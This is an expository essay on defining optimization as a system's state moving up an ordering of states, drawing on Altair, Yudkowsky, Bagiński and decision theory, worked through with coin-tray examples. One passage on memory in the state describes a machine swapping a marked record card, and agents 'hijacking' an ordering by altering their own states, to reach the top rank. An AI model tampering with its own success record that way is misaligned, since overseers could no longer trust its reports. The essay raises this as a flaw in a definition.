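# Optimization defined by an ordering: what it means to push a system up a ranking of states without a utility function

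## What the definition says and where it comes from

In agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to work out mathematically what agents and goals are, some researchers say that a system undergoes optimization when its state reliably moves up a ranking of its possible states. The ranking specifies which of two states is better but not by how much, so the definition does not use a utility function, the set of numbers with which decision theorists express how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a crater undergoes optimization in this sense if lower positions rank higher. So does a rocket that carries samples home from another planet and, according to the definition's proponents, life under natural selection.

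The definition is general because it requires only an ordering of states. Alex Altair, the researcher who has done most to develop it, argues in *Order-theoretic optimization*, a page on the wiki of the agent foundations research group Dovetail, that a theorem with fewer premises applies to more things and that a sparer definition is often easier to think with. He concedes that an ordering is enough to tell whether a system is moving up the ranking, but that comparing how strongly two systems do so would typically require something more, such as a probability measure or even a utility function.

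### States, an ordering and an update rule

A state is a complete description of the system at one moment. An update rule f takes each state s to the next state, f(s), or, if chance is involved, to a probability distribution over next states. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the system passes through.

The definition also includes an ordering of the states, where s ≼ t means that t ranks at least as high as s. The ordering must compare every pair, so for any s and t, either s ≼ t or t ≼ s. It must also be transitive, so if s ≼ t and t ≼ u, then s ≼ u. If both s ≼ t and t ≼ s hold, the two states are tied, and states tied with one another form a level. If only s ≼ t holds, t ranks strictly higher, written s ≺ t. Such a ranking is usually called a total preorder or weak ordering (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*,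 2006).

A system undergoes optimization with respect to ≼ when its update rule f reliably sends states to higher ones. In the simplest case, s ≺ f(s) for every state s below the top level, and states at the top level stay there. "Reliably" is the only word in the definition that the formalism leaves imprecise, because it is also meant to cover the many systems that rise in the long run but occasionally fall back.

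For example, three coins on a tray, each heads or tails up, have eight possible arrangements, which are the states. Ranking them by the number of heads, as Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) does with three coin flips, gives four levels. A machine attached to the tray changes the arrangement in steps. Machine T turns one tail to heads at each step and stops when it reaches three heads. Which tail it turns doesn't affect the level it reaches, but fixing a choice, say the leftmost, makes its rule a function. Machine F turns every coin over at each step.

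| Heads showing | Arrangements in the level | Machine T leads to | Machine F leads to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 head | 3 heads |
| 1 | 3 | 2 heads | 2 heads |
| 2 | 3 | 3 heads | 1 head |
| 3 | 1 | 3 heads | 0 heads |

T brings the tray to three heads within three steps from any start and keeps it there. F increases the number of heads in half of the eight arrangements, and it takes the all-tails tray to three heads in one step, where T needs three. But F loses any gain at the next step, so T optimizes the tray with respect to the number of heads and F does not.

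The phrase "with respect to" matters because the same process can move a system up one ordering and down another. If the same arrangements are ranked by the number of tails, T steadily moves the tray to the bottom of the ranking. Altair requires whoever applies the definition to supply the ordering, because for any criterion one can imagine a process that improves the state by that criterion, and ruling some criteria out by definition would be arbitrary.

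### Ordinal and cardinal

The definition uses only the order of the tray's levels. Numbering them 0 to 3 is the obvious choice, and T then gains one point per step, but the labels 0, 1, 2 and 50 would serve equally well, and with those the last turn of a coin gains 48 points. Whether the last turn is worth more than the first two together depends on the labels, so the ordering doesn't determine it. The ordering does determine that T climbs, which is true under either labelling. A property is ordinal if it is unchanged by every strictly increasing relabelling of the levels, and cardinal if it depends on the sizes of the gaps between them.

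Both kinds of scale are familiar outside decision theory. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, talc is 1 and topaz is 8. A geologist can infer from these numbers that topaz scratches talc, but not how many times harder it is. On the Celsius scale, differences can also be compared, so the difference between 41° and 43° is the same as the difference between 27° and 29°.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that any ordering of finitely many states can be represented with numbers if it compares every pair and is transitive. These numbers form an ordinal utility function, but they hold no information beyond the ranking itself. Altair leaves them out. Infinitely many sets of numbers would express the same ordering, and some orderings of infinite sets of states don't fit on a number line.

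Economists also argued over the distinction between orderings and magnitudes. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that social scientists should confine themselves to ordinal comparisons because nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, reintroduced magnitudes by deriving them from choices between gambles.

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that their expected value ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. These preferences give only an ordering. Suppose she is also indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and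 Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4, the lottery's expected utility. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both rank every lottery the same way, so neither is more correct. Since adding a constant to all the utilities or multiplying them all by a positive number preserves the ranking, "Bangkok has utility 4" and "Bangkok is four times as good as Amsterdam" mean nothing by themselves. Ratios of utility differences are meaningful, because subtraction removes the added constant and division removes the multiplier. On either scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

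Another example, in the same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, shows why that ratio matters. A walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She most prefers to be dry with her hands free, then to be dry but carrying an umbrella, and least of all to be wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it. The step from wet to dry but carrying an umbrella is half of the distance from worst to best in the first case and a third in the second. She should take the umbrella if that fraction is above 0.4, the chance of a dry day, and leave it if the fraction is below 0.4. Her ranking of the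 three outcomes is therefore not enough to determine what she should do.

Altair leaves utility out because utilities, as he understands them, serve to decide between probabilistic outcomes, and measuring optimization does not require that. The ball in the crater, for example, makes no such decision. In a footnote to the 2023 draft, he writes that the state ordering is "emphatically not a utility function". He uses the same point to separate optimization from agency in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Optimization, he says there, is only about the state going up an ordering. Agents are the things that have utility functions, because they have to pick actions whose results are uncertain.

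### Where the idea comes from

The ordering entered the discussion through two blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In the first, *Optimization* (2008), he tried to explain what he meant by intelligence. He observed that very few arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would produce a car, and that most vehicles one could build from those atoms would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. The Corolla is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but it is optimized, because its designers had to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of designs. In his account, believing that someone is a powerful intelligence means expecting the world to end up in states that rank high in that person's preference ordering, even if one cannot predict the actions that will lead there.

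Yudkowsky introduced his ordering together with a measure. Both that post and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), from October of the same year, are about how to quantify the power of a mind or mindlike process, and the number he proposes reflects how rare it would be to do equally well by chance. He also noted that a ranking is not enough to judge the wisdom of a plan with uncertain results, because that requires knowing or inferring the mind's utility function.

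Altair describes his 2023 draft as a distillation of earlier work and says that his formalization remains essentially Yudkowsky's idea. But Yudkowsky's posts mostly use the rise up the ordering as a step toward a numerical measure, whereas Altair defines optimization as the rise itself, which occurs when the state improves over time by some criterion. Measuring how much optimization occurs also requires a probability distribution over the states. Altair was wary of the word "preference" because it suggests an agent with the ranking somewhere in its mind, which he regarded as a useful special case. A companion piece from the same month, Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), builds further measures from the same parts, including one for systems that would drift up or down the ordering by default.

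Altair posted both texts as unfinished drafts and warned in the first that it did not completely reflect his best current understanding. In *About this wiki*, he asks readers of Dovetail's wiki, which he also wrote, to take its statements about optimization as opinion, in a field whose members agree on very little. By May 2024 the definition was being called the ordinal definition of optimization, and a critic on the forum LessWrong doubted that it was of much use, chiefly because comparing one system with another seemed to reintroduce real-valued scores.

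### Two other things called optimization

Most people in technical settings know the word "optimization" as numerical optimization, which means finding the input that makes a mathematical function as small or as large as possible. A computer minimizing a function fits the ordering definition. Its states include the current candidate, candidates with lower function values rank higher, and the computer reaches better ones over time. Numerical optimization differs from the crater example because the function is given in advance as part of a problem, and the task is to find a point. Nobody has posed a problem in the crater. An observer supplies the ordering as a description of the system, and the system's physical state moves up that ordering.

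The other sense is closer to AI safety and easier to confuse with this one. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper by Hubinger and colleagues that Altair quotes to set it aside, counts a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective and represents that objective explicitly. This definition depends on the system's internal mechanism. Machine T could be a crude arm that tips over the first tail it touches and has no internal representation of the number of heads. Or it could be a computer that lists the arrangements within reach, counts the heads in each and picks the best. The coins pass through the same states either way, so the ordering definition treats the two versions the same, but only the computer is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

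Altair holds that these narrower concepts are all examples of what he means by optimization. This is nearly right, but internal search doesn't always move the system up the original ordering. If the computer's arm breaks, the computer keeps searching but the coins stay where they are. The claim still holds if we count the computer's memory as part of the state and rank states by the best arrangement it has found so far, but that is a different ordering.

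### How much the definition takes in

Altair's draft deliberately uses three very different examples. In the first, space probes land all over an imaginary planet covered in craters and roll downhill until they cluster at the bottoms. States are ordered by height, with lower being better, and the probes would reach the bottoms almost regardless of what was inside them. In the second, a rocket takes off from the same planet to bring samples to Earth. This ordering is much more selective, since any state with the samples safely on Earth ranks high and nearly all others tie for last. The rocket's internal structure matters enormously, because a small fault in the engine or guidance leaves the samples in one of those lowest-ranked states. The third example, biological evolution, has no target written down anywhere and no central part that steers it.

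Evolution fits the definition least well, and Yudkowsky had already noted a case where it doesn't fit. Allele A can displace allele B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. A population that goes through this cycle is not moving up a ranking, because no transitive ranking could place each allele above the one it displaces.

The definition does not require a line between an agent that optimizes and an environment that is optimized in any of these cases. One could draw such a line around machine T's arm, but in the crater it is hard to say whether the probe, the slope or gravity does the optimizing. Altair's terminology in Dovetail's *Optimization* reflects this. An "optimizing system" is one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering, while "optimizer" is kept for cases where the states have some notion of location and the climb can be traced to one region. Yudkowsky spoke of "optimization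 processes" for a similar reason. He wanted a term that covered natural selection, and he pointed out that even a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science to produce, as well as a crew of engineers.

A reader of Altair's draft objected that a solar flare would probably qualify by these criteria, and Altair agreed. He regards agency as a special kind of optimization and expects the dangerous AI systems to be agents, but he thinks the study of agents will go better once people agree on the wider class. That is a reasonable bet about research strategy, but with a definition this broad, calling something an optimizing system conveys little until one knows the ordering.

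Yudkowsky's own usage was stricter. He wrote that if a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to say that it wants to, because "it always comes up heads" is enough. He thought that talk of optimization is useful when an observer cannot follow a system's intermediate steps but can still predict where it will end up, as with a chess program that is sure to win by moves nobody can guess. Machine T would hardly qualify, since its rule is as short as any statement of its goal. Yudkowsky accepted that what counts as optimization then depends partly on the observer, and that a powerful enough mind might predict a human being mechanically, without referring to goals. On Altair's definition, once someone has fixed the states and the ordering, whether the system climbs does not depend on how well anyone can predict it.

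## Choosing the states and the ordering

Before anyone can judge whether a system climbs, someone has to decide what its states are and how they rank.

### How much a state includes

In Altair's *Draft*, the "universe" that a state describes can be quite small. For the probes in the crater, he thinks a model of the possible surface shapes is probably detailed enough. For the rocket, he would track how the available atoms form molecules. He ignores particles on the far side of the planet because they make no difference to what happens nearby.

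The description of a state must contain whatever the update rule depends on. On the tray of three coins, machine T turns the leftmost tail to heads at each step and machine F turns every coin over. In both cases the current number of heads determines the next number, so an observer could use that number as the state. The number is not enough for a machine that turns over only the leftmost coin. A tray with one head then goes to two heads if the leftmost coin shows tails and to none if it shows heads, so the observer needs the full arrangement. The description must also distinguish any two situations that the ordering ranks differently. According to Dovetail's wiki, the definition requires of time only that one of any two moments comes before the other, so it covers systems that move in steps and systems that move continuously.

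A state's rank does not depend on what the state will lead to. In Altair's example, samples sitting in an intact rocket rank no higher than samples that blew up after launch, since neither set is on Earth. If states were ranked by their destination, a deterministic system that settles down could never climb the ranking, because each state on a trajectory has the same destination as the next one. Under T, for example, every arrangement ends at three heads, so all eight would tie and T could never move the tray up.

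### Writing the past into the state

Suppose the tray's owner wants three heads but also wants the tray never to have shown three tails. T can reach three heads from one head, which satisfies her, or from three tails, which doesn't. Both trajectories end in the same arrangement, so a ranking of arrangements can't place one outcome above the other.

She can fix this by enlarging the state. She puts a card beside the tray and marks it permanently the first time the tray shows three tails. A state is now an arrangement plus a clean or marked card, which gives 15 possible states, since three tails never occurs with a clean card. She ranks every state with a clean card above every state with a marked one, and ranks by number of heads within each group. T still climbs from each of the 13 states that don't already show three heads, although from a marked start it never reaches the top level. If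 F starts from three heads and a clean card, after two steps the tray shows three heads again but the card is marked. F has therefore fallen permanently in the new ordering, although it is back at its starting rank in the old one.

The tray needs the card because T destroys information about the past. Under F, each arrangement has exactly one predecessor, so the current arrangement and the number of steps taken determine the whole history. Under T, all eight starting arrangements lead to three heads, so an observer who sees only the final tray can't tell which arrangement it started from. This merging is typical of systems that move up an ordering from many states to a few.

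Decision theorists also add memory to the state. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. He carries the relevant past forward in a "preference memory". Under further conditions, he splits this memory into separate coordinates for beliefs and tastes.

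Memory can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose the owner replaces the card with a counter that records the number of moments at which the tray has shown three heads, and ranks states by the counter alone. Starting from three heads, F produces the counts 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. F now rises steadily in the ranking, although it loses every head it gains, because no system can fall in an ordering based on a counter that only increases. If the state contained the entire history, an ordering could express any preference about the past, but no state would ever recur, so it would be very easy to fit an ordering to whatever happened.

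In *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, Bagiński (2024) considers judging a system by all the states along its trajectory, and quotes a comment in which Altair defends ranking only momentary states. Altair argues that the goodness of later states "totally screens off" that of earlier ones. If an agent values remembering that something happened, Altair argues, its memory is part of its mind and therefore part of the total state, so the ordering can take account of it.

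This works for someone who values the memory, but the owner of the tray cares about what happened, not about the card. A machine with access to the card might swap it for a clean one and reach the top level without changing the past. Bagiński ranks only the environment's states partly to exclude a similar trick, in which agents "hijack" the ordering by changing their own internal states. But this also excludes an agent's memories from the ranking. The owner's best option is probably to stipulate an accurate record as part of the formal state and give the machine no way to alter it, even if no physical object on the tray corresponds to that record.

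### Transitivity and ties

Writing out an ordering pair by pair is usually impractical, since even a hundred coins have 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements. Altair notes that one instead uses a procedure that takes two states and returns which ranks higher. If the procedure computes a number for each state, such as the number of heads, and compares the numbers, the ordering is automatically transitive and complete.

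A procedure that compares states directly can return to its starting state even though every step is an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison she finds the other two colours equally attractive. If she starts with box 3 and keeps exchanging her box for one she prefers, she takes box 2, then box 1, and then box 3 again. Transitivity rules out such cycles, so a series of steps up always ends higher than it began.

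Ties must also be transitive, so "tied" can't mean "indistinguishable". In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a thousand cups of coffee contain from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, and nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. If indistinguishable cups tied, all thousand would have to tie, yet someone who dislikes sugar prefers the first cup to the last. For that person, a process that removed one grain at a time would improve the coffee a great deal, even though no single step would be noticeable.

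When two cups taste the same to the drinker, comparing each with a third cup can show which should rank higher. Suppose she notices differences of 100 grains or more. She can't tell the cup with 0 grains from the cup with 1, but the cup with 100 grains tastes worse to her than the cup with 0 and no different from the cup with 1. The cup with 0 grains should therefore rank above the cup with 1. Some third cup separates every neighbouring pair in this way, so these comparisons give a strict ranking of all thousand cups.

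### When some pairs do not compare

Altair allows ties but not missing comparisons, because an observer has to know whether the process got above a given state. A missing comparison would also overstate the number of bits of optimization, which depends on how many states are at least as good as the one reached.

Completeness is a stronger demand here than in everyday choice. The encyclopedia points out that someone who prefers A to B, C, D and E can choose A without ranking the other four. But an observer who watches a system go from E to B needs a ranking of those two to tell whether the system moved up. More information or reflection can fill some gaps in a ranking, but others may be permanent, as when someone can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

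Gaps in the ordering arise easily when there are two goals. Suppose the tray's owner wants many heads and wants neighbouring coins to match. One arrangement is a Pareto improvement on another if it does at least as well on both goals and better on at least one. If each arrangement does better on a different goal, the two are incomparable.

| Arrangement | Heads | Matching neighbours | T leads to | Pareto comparison |
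| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 0 | 2 | HTT | None |
| HTT | 1 | 1 | HHT | Higher |
| THT | 1 | 0 | HHT | Higher |
| TTH | 1 | 1 | HTH | None |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | HHH | Higher |
| HTH | 2 | 0 | HHH | Higher |
| THH | 2 | 1 | HHH | Higher |
| HHH | 3 | 2 | HHH | Same state |

From TTT and TTH, T's next step gains a head but loses a matching pair. If moving up requires every step to be a Pareto improvement, T doesn't meet that requirement from these two starts, even though it always reaches HHH, which ranks above every other arrangement.

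A rule that only forbids steps to a lower state would still let a process end lower than it started. The process could go from HHT to TTT and then to HTT, since neither step connects comparable arrangements, and end with fewer heads and the same number of matching pairs. The owner also can't treat missing comparisons as ties, because HHT would then tie with TTT, and TTT with HTT, although HHT is strictly better than HTT.

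It makes more sense to compare the starting state with a later one and to claim a rise only if the later state is a Pareto improvement. Such a claim holds however one fills the gaps in the ranking. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that one can always complete a partial ranking without contradicting its existing comparisons. If the partial ranking doesn't order two states, some completions put the first on top and others the second. "T brings the tray from TTT to a higher state within three steps" is true in every completion, while "T's first step from TTT goes up" is true in only some. If the owner's second goal were as many tails as possible, the goals would conflict completely, and no process could move the tray up or down by this standard.

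Someone who wants a complete ordering has to decide how the goals trade off. She could award one point per head and w points per matching pair. T's first step from TTT then changes the score by 1 − w, so it raises the score only if w is below 1, and the two separate rankings don't determine w. Or she could give one goal strict priority and use the other only to break ties. If heads come first, T climbs at every step until it reaches HHH. If matching neighbours come first, its first step from TTT goes down. Strict priority doesn't require choosing w, but it lets the smallest gain on the first goal outweigh any loss on the second. Every method has some drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining several rankings can meet four plausible-seeming conditions and always produce a complete, transitive ordering.

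### Whether numbers can replace the ordering

Numbers can represent any ordering with finitely or countably many levels. Countably many means that the levels can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on without missing any. Fishburn proves this in *Ordinal measurement* by listing the levels in any order. The first level on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, and each level's number is the total weight of the levels that rank below it. If one level ranks above another, it gets a larger number because its total includes the weight of the lower level as well as the weights of everything below that level.

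The list's order affects the numbers but not the ranking of the states. Listing the tray's levels from zero heads to three gives them the numbers 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, which makes each further head seem to be worth less than the one before. Reversing the list gives the levels from zero to three heads the numbers 0, 1/16, 3/16 and 7/16, which makes each further head seem to be worth more, although only the order of the list has changed.

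This result also corrects the claim, in the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, that some complete and transitive orderings of finite sets have no numerical representation. The counterexample cited there, by the economist Gerard Debreu, requires an uncountable set, which is a set whose members can't all be put in a list, even an infinite one.

With uncountably many levels, numbers can represent the ordering only if it has a countable order-dense subset. This is a countable collection of levels with a member between any two levels outside it. In *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, Varma (1989) describes the condition as well known and says that the modern proof rests on a theorem by Georg Cantor about ordered sets. Debreu proved theorems on numerical representation in 1954. Heights in the crater meet the condition because a fraction lies between any two different heights,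 and the fractions are countable.

No utility function u can represent a strict priority between two continuous goals. Suppose each state is a pair of real numbers (x, y), and pairs rank by x first and by y only if their x values are equal, as a dictionary orders two-letter words. This is the lexicographic ordering of the plane. Dean gives a short proof of the result in *Utility Maximization 2*.

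Suppose such a function u exists. For every real number a, the pair (a, 2) ranks above (a, 1), so u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1), and there is an interval between the two values. If b is greater than a, then (b, 1) ranks above (a, 2), so the whole interval for b lies above the interval for a. No two of these intervals overlap, and each contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers. Cantor showed that there are not, so u can't exist.

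A rocket could have such an ordering if its designers ranked outcomes by the mass of samples returned and used leftover fuel only to break ties. If both quantities vary continuously, no single numerical score represents the ranking. If the samples come in sealed vials, the designers could score each outcome by adding the number of vials to the fraction of fuel left, provided that fraction is always below 1. Economists usually rule out rankings that no score can represent by assuming continuity, which means roughly that if one option beats another, options very close to the first also beat options very close to the second. The ranking by sample mass violates this because losing even the tiniest amount of sample outweighs any saving in fuel.

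The same problem can arise without two goals. For example, we can rank the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero and, when two are equally distant, put the positive one just above the negative one. Each such pair again needs its own interval, so the same proof applies. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma criticizes the finance theorists Fama and Miller for claiming that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function. He adds that some orderings can't be represented even by giving each state an infinite list of numbers and comparing the lists in dictionary order, unless the lists are uncountably long.

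An ordering is therefore more general than a score, but this is probably not the best reason for using one. A computer that simulates the rocket stores mass and fuel to finite precision, so it has finitely many states and a score always exists. The tray's two sets of numbers give a more practical reason, since anyone who sees 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 is likely to think the sizes of the gaps mean something.

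### Whose ordering it is

Yudkowsky wrote in *Measuring Optimization Power* of "the agent or optimization process's preference ordering", and Bagiński also calls the ranking of states a preference ordering. One of Bagiński's examples is a container with a different gas in each half. Mixing raises the gases' entropy, a measure of disorder, so the container moves up an ordering that ranks higher entropy higher, although nothing in the container prefers higher entropy. Dovetail's wiki accepts the term but cautions that a system may contain "no one" to say what is better, and that a ball doesn't feel good about rolling downhill.

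Philosophers usually mean something narrower by "preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as an evaluation that compares two things and belongs to an agent, which may be a person or a group. The gas's ordering is comparative, but it isn't an evaluation and doesn't belong to an agent. Economists have sometimes tried to define preferences without referring to the mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choices alone, though most economists did not follow him. Even his definition would not obviously cover the gas, which has no alternatives to choose from.

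The mathematics is the same whether or not an ordering is called a preference. Logicians use the same rules for what a person prefers and for what is better in some impersonal sense, and they call both subjects preference logic. Someone who calls an ordering like the gas's a preference can therefore prove the same theorems, but may bring in arguments that apply only to agents.

The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump, an example philosophers use to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes. Starting with A, she pays to get C, then B, then A again, and ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less. This argument does not apply to the population in Yudkowsky's example, whose alleles displace one another in a cycle, because no money is lost and the cycle is not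 a mistake. For systems like this, transitivity is a condition on the observer's description.

Altair objects that the word suggests a ranking in some agent's mind, and this objection also applies to the tray. An observer can correctly say that T moves the tray up an ordering that ranks more heads higher, even if T contains no ranking and its owner prefers tails.

A person with a preference can state it in advance, and others can then check the outcome against it. But when an observer ranks the states of a gas by entropy, nobody holds that ordering as a preference, so the observer has to justify it in some other way. Otherwise, a critic may suspect that the observer picked the ordering to fit the result.

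## Judging whether a system moves up the ordering

Once an observer has fixed the states and the ordering, she still needs a test for which trajectories count as moving up. The choice of test isn't obvious even in a deterministic system, where each starting state has exactly one trajectory and she avoids the added difficulties of random outcomes. Bagiński considers several candidates and finds that each either excludes systems that should count or leaves something for the observer to choose.

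Machine C, a third machine for the tray of coins, helps to compare the tests. It builds a row of heads from the left, taking TTT to HTT, then HHT, then HHH, where it stops. From any other arrangement, it first turns every coin to tails and then starts building. The table gives the number of heads after each step.

| Machine and start | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
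| T from TTT | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| F from TTT | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| T from THH | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| F from THH | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C from THH | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

### Every step at least as good as the last

The simplest test is whether each state on the trajectory ranks at least as high as the one before. Whatever the starting state, T passes and F fails. C passes from TTT but fails from THH, even though it still reaches three heads and stays there.

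Excluding C is a serious fault, because many systems get worse first in order to do better later. In the toolbox *Draft*, Altair sketches a trajectory that dips before overtaking a steadily rising one, and calls this pattern investing. He thinks it could be a sign that the system contains an agent, since an agent may understand the trade-off and deliberately accept worse states for a while. A test that forbids every step down would exclude some of the systems that interest him most.

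The test is also too permissive, since a rock that never moves passes it under every ordering. We could require every step below the top level to go strictly up, but then the rocket that brings samples home would fail, because nearly all the states before its landing tie for last. Requiring no steps down and at least one step up would exclude the rock and admit the rocket, but it would still exclude C.

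### The level at a chosen time

Another test depends only on the level at some end time, not on the route. The best of several machines is the one that has brought the tray highest by that time. C does as well as T if the observer waits four steps.

The result depends on the end time. Starting from TTT, F is ahead of T after one step, T is ahead after two, and they are level after three. Sometimes the task sets the end time, as when a process runs for a fixed number of steps, but otherwise the observer has to choose it. Altair's sketch includes a trajectory that stays low for a long time and then rises quickly past the others. An observer who stopped early would rank it last.

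Altair's comment that later states screen off earlier ones supports judging by a single moment. If the ordering covers everything that matters, a tray that shows three heads now is no worse for having shown none earlier. But the comment leaves open which moment to use, and an endless trajectory has no last state to screen off all the earlier ones.

The observer could instead wait until the trajectory settles and use the level it settles at. T settles within three steps, but F never does. For many systems it is unclear what settling means. Bagiński points out that the observer would have to choose a test of convergence, such as how long the level must stay the same, which is again a free choice. Altair's late riser could pass such a test while still low.

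For a small deterministic system, though, this problem can be solved exactly. The tray has eight arrangements, so one must recur within eight steps, and from then on the trajectory repeats the same cycle. T's cycle contains only HHH. Starting from TTT, F's cycle alternates between TTT and HHH. From the third step on, F therefore ties with T after an odd number of steps and ranks below it after an even number, so T does at least as well at any of these end times. The method is less useful for large systems, since with a hundred coins the first recurrence could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps. It also fails if the state contains a counter that only increases, because then no state recurs.

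### Why the observer can't average

Two cycles are harder to compare when neither is at least as high as the other at every step. Suppose system X alternates between 0 and 3 heads and system Y between 1 and 2. Both could be trays with machine F, with X started from TTT and Y from HTT. Y is higher after an even number of steps, and X is higher after an odd number.

It is tempting to compare their averages, but an average depends on the labels of the levels.

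| Labels for 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads | Mean for X | Mean for Y | Higher mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | 5 | 1.5 | X |
| 0, 8, 9, 10 | 5 | 8.5 | Y |

All three sets of labels express the same ordering. Bagiński considers numbering the levels upward from zero but dismisses this as "an unjustified hack". That seems right, because the ordering doesn't imply that the levels are equally spaced.

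### Which summaries the ordering allows

Mathematicians who study measurement scales have worked out which summaries can be used when only the order of the levels matters. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the levels at n moments, and let M be a rule that turns them into a single level. M is order-invariant if relabelling the levels before applying M gives the same result as relabelling afterwards. In symbols, M(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)) = φ(M(x₁, …, xₙ)) for every strictly increasing φ that maps the scale onto itself.

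If the scale is an open interval, such as all the real numbers, an order-invariant rule M can only return one of the levels it was given. *On Order Invariant Synthesizing Functions* (Marichal, 2002) gives a short proof, and *Means on ordered sets* (Ovchinnikov, 1996) had already proved the result for means. Suppose the levels at three moments are 1, 2 and 5, and M returns 3. Some order-preserving relabelling keeps 1, 2 and 5 fixed but moves 3 to 4. M's inputs haven't changed, so it must still return 3, but order-invariance requires it to return 4. The same argument rules out every value except 1, 2 and 5.

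We can also require the rule to be symmetric, so that the result doesn't depend on when each level occurred, and non-decreasing, so that raising the level at any moment never lowers the result. Marichal shows that the only rules left are the order statistics, which return the kth lowest of the n levels for some fixed k. These include the minimum, the maximum and, if n is odd, the median. Requiring the rule to be continuous instead of non-decreasing gives the same list.

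Other rules become available if we drop either condition. The survey *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) gives the mode as an example of a rule that is order-invariant and symmetric but can fall when a level rises. It defines the mode as the most frequent level, or the lowest of these if several are equally frequent. The mode of 1, 3 and 3 is 3, but if one of the 3s rises to 4, the mode drops to 1. Without symmetry, the allowed rules are all those built from the levels at particular moments by taking minimums and maximums. Examples are the level at a chosen end time and the lowest level over the last ten steps.

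M could instead return a score on a scale other than the levels, as long as relabelling the levels never changed which of two trajectories scored higher. This adds very little, because Marichal shows that if such a score is continuous and symmetric, it is either the same for all trajectories or a strictly increasing or decreasing function of one order statistic.

The economists Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts found a similar result around 1980 in social choice theory, where the levels belong to people in a society instead of moments in time. They looked for ways to rank policies when only the order of people's welfare levels is meaningful. Suppose the ranking depends only on these levels, treats everyone alike, and puts one policy above another whenever everyone is better off under the first. Then one fixed position, such as the worst-off or the third worst-off, decides every comparison in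 which the levels at that position differ. The rule may use other positions to break ties, for instance by comparing the second worst-off when the worst-off tie, and so on.

Applied to moments, this last rule ranks all trajectories of the same length without assigning numbers to them. Bagiński suggests looking for conditions under which an ordering of states yields an ordering of trajectories, and this rule is one answer. However, it gives absolute priority to the lowest point of a trajectory, and few people would want that for C, whose trajectory from THH includes a state with zero heads.

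Whether X or Y ranks higher depends on which position in their sorted levels is compared. Over an even number of moments, X spends half of them at 0 heads and half at 3, while Y spends half at 1 and half at 2. Any position in the lower half of the sorted levels therefore favours Y, and any position in the upper half favours X. Bagiński observes that a high position favours a system that hits a peak once, while a low one favours a system that keeps its state from degrading. Splitting the trajectory into episodes and comparing those still requires the observer to choose where to split it and how to summarize each episode.

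### Rules that refer to particular levels

These theorems assume a scale with no highest or lowest level. The tray has both, which makes some additional rules possible. Marichal gives one that returns the top level if the system ever reaches it and otherwise returns the lowest level the system reached. This rule is symmetric and its result never falls when a level rises, but it isn't an order statistic. It summarizes X as 3 heads and Y as 1.

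A more useful exception is to choose a level in advance and count how often the system is at or above it. Relabeling the levels doesn't change the count, as long as we relabel the chosen level too. Which system scores higher can depend on the level chosen. Y always shows at least one head, while X does so half the time, but X shows three heads half the time and Y never does. The theorems exclude this method because they require a rule that works the same way everywhere on the scale, and such a rule can't single out a level such as "two heads".

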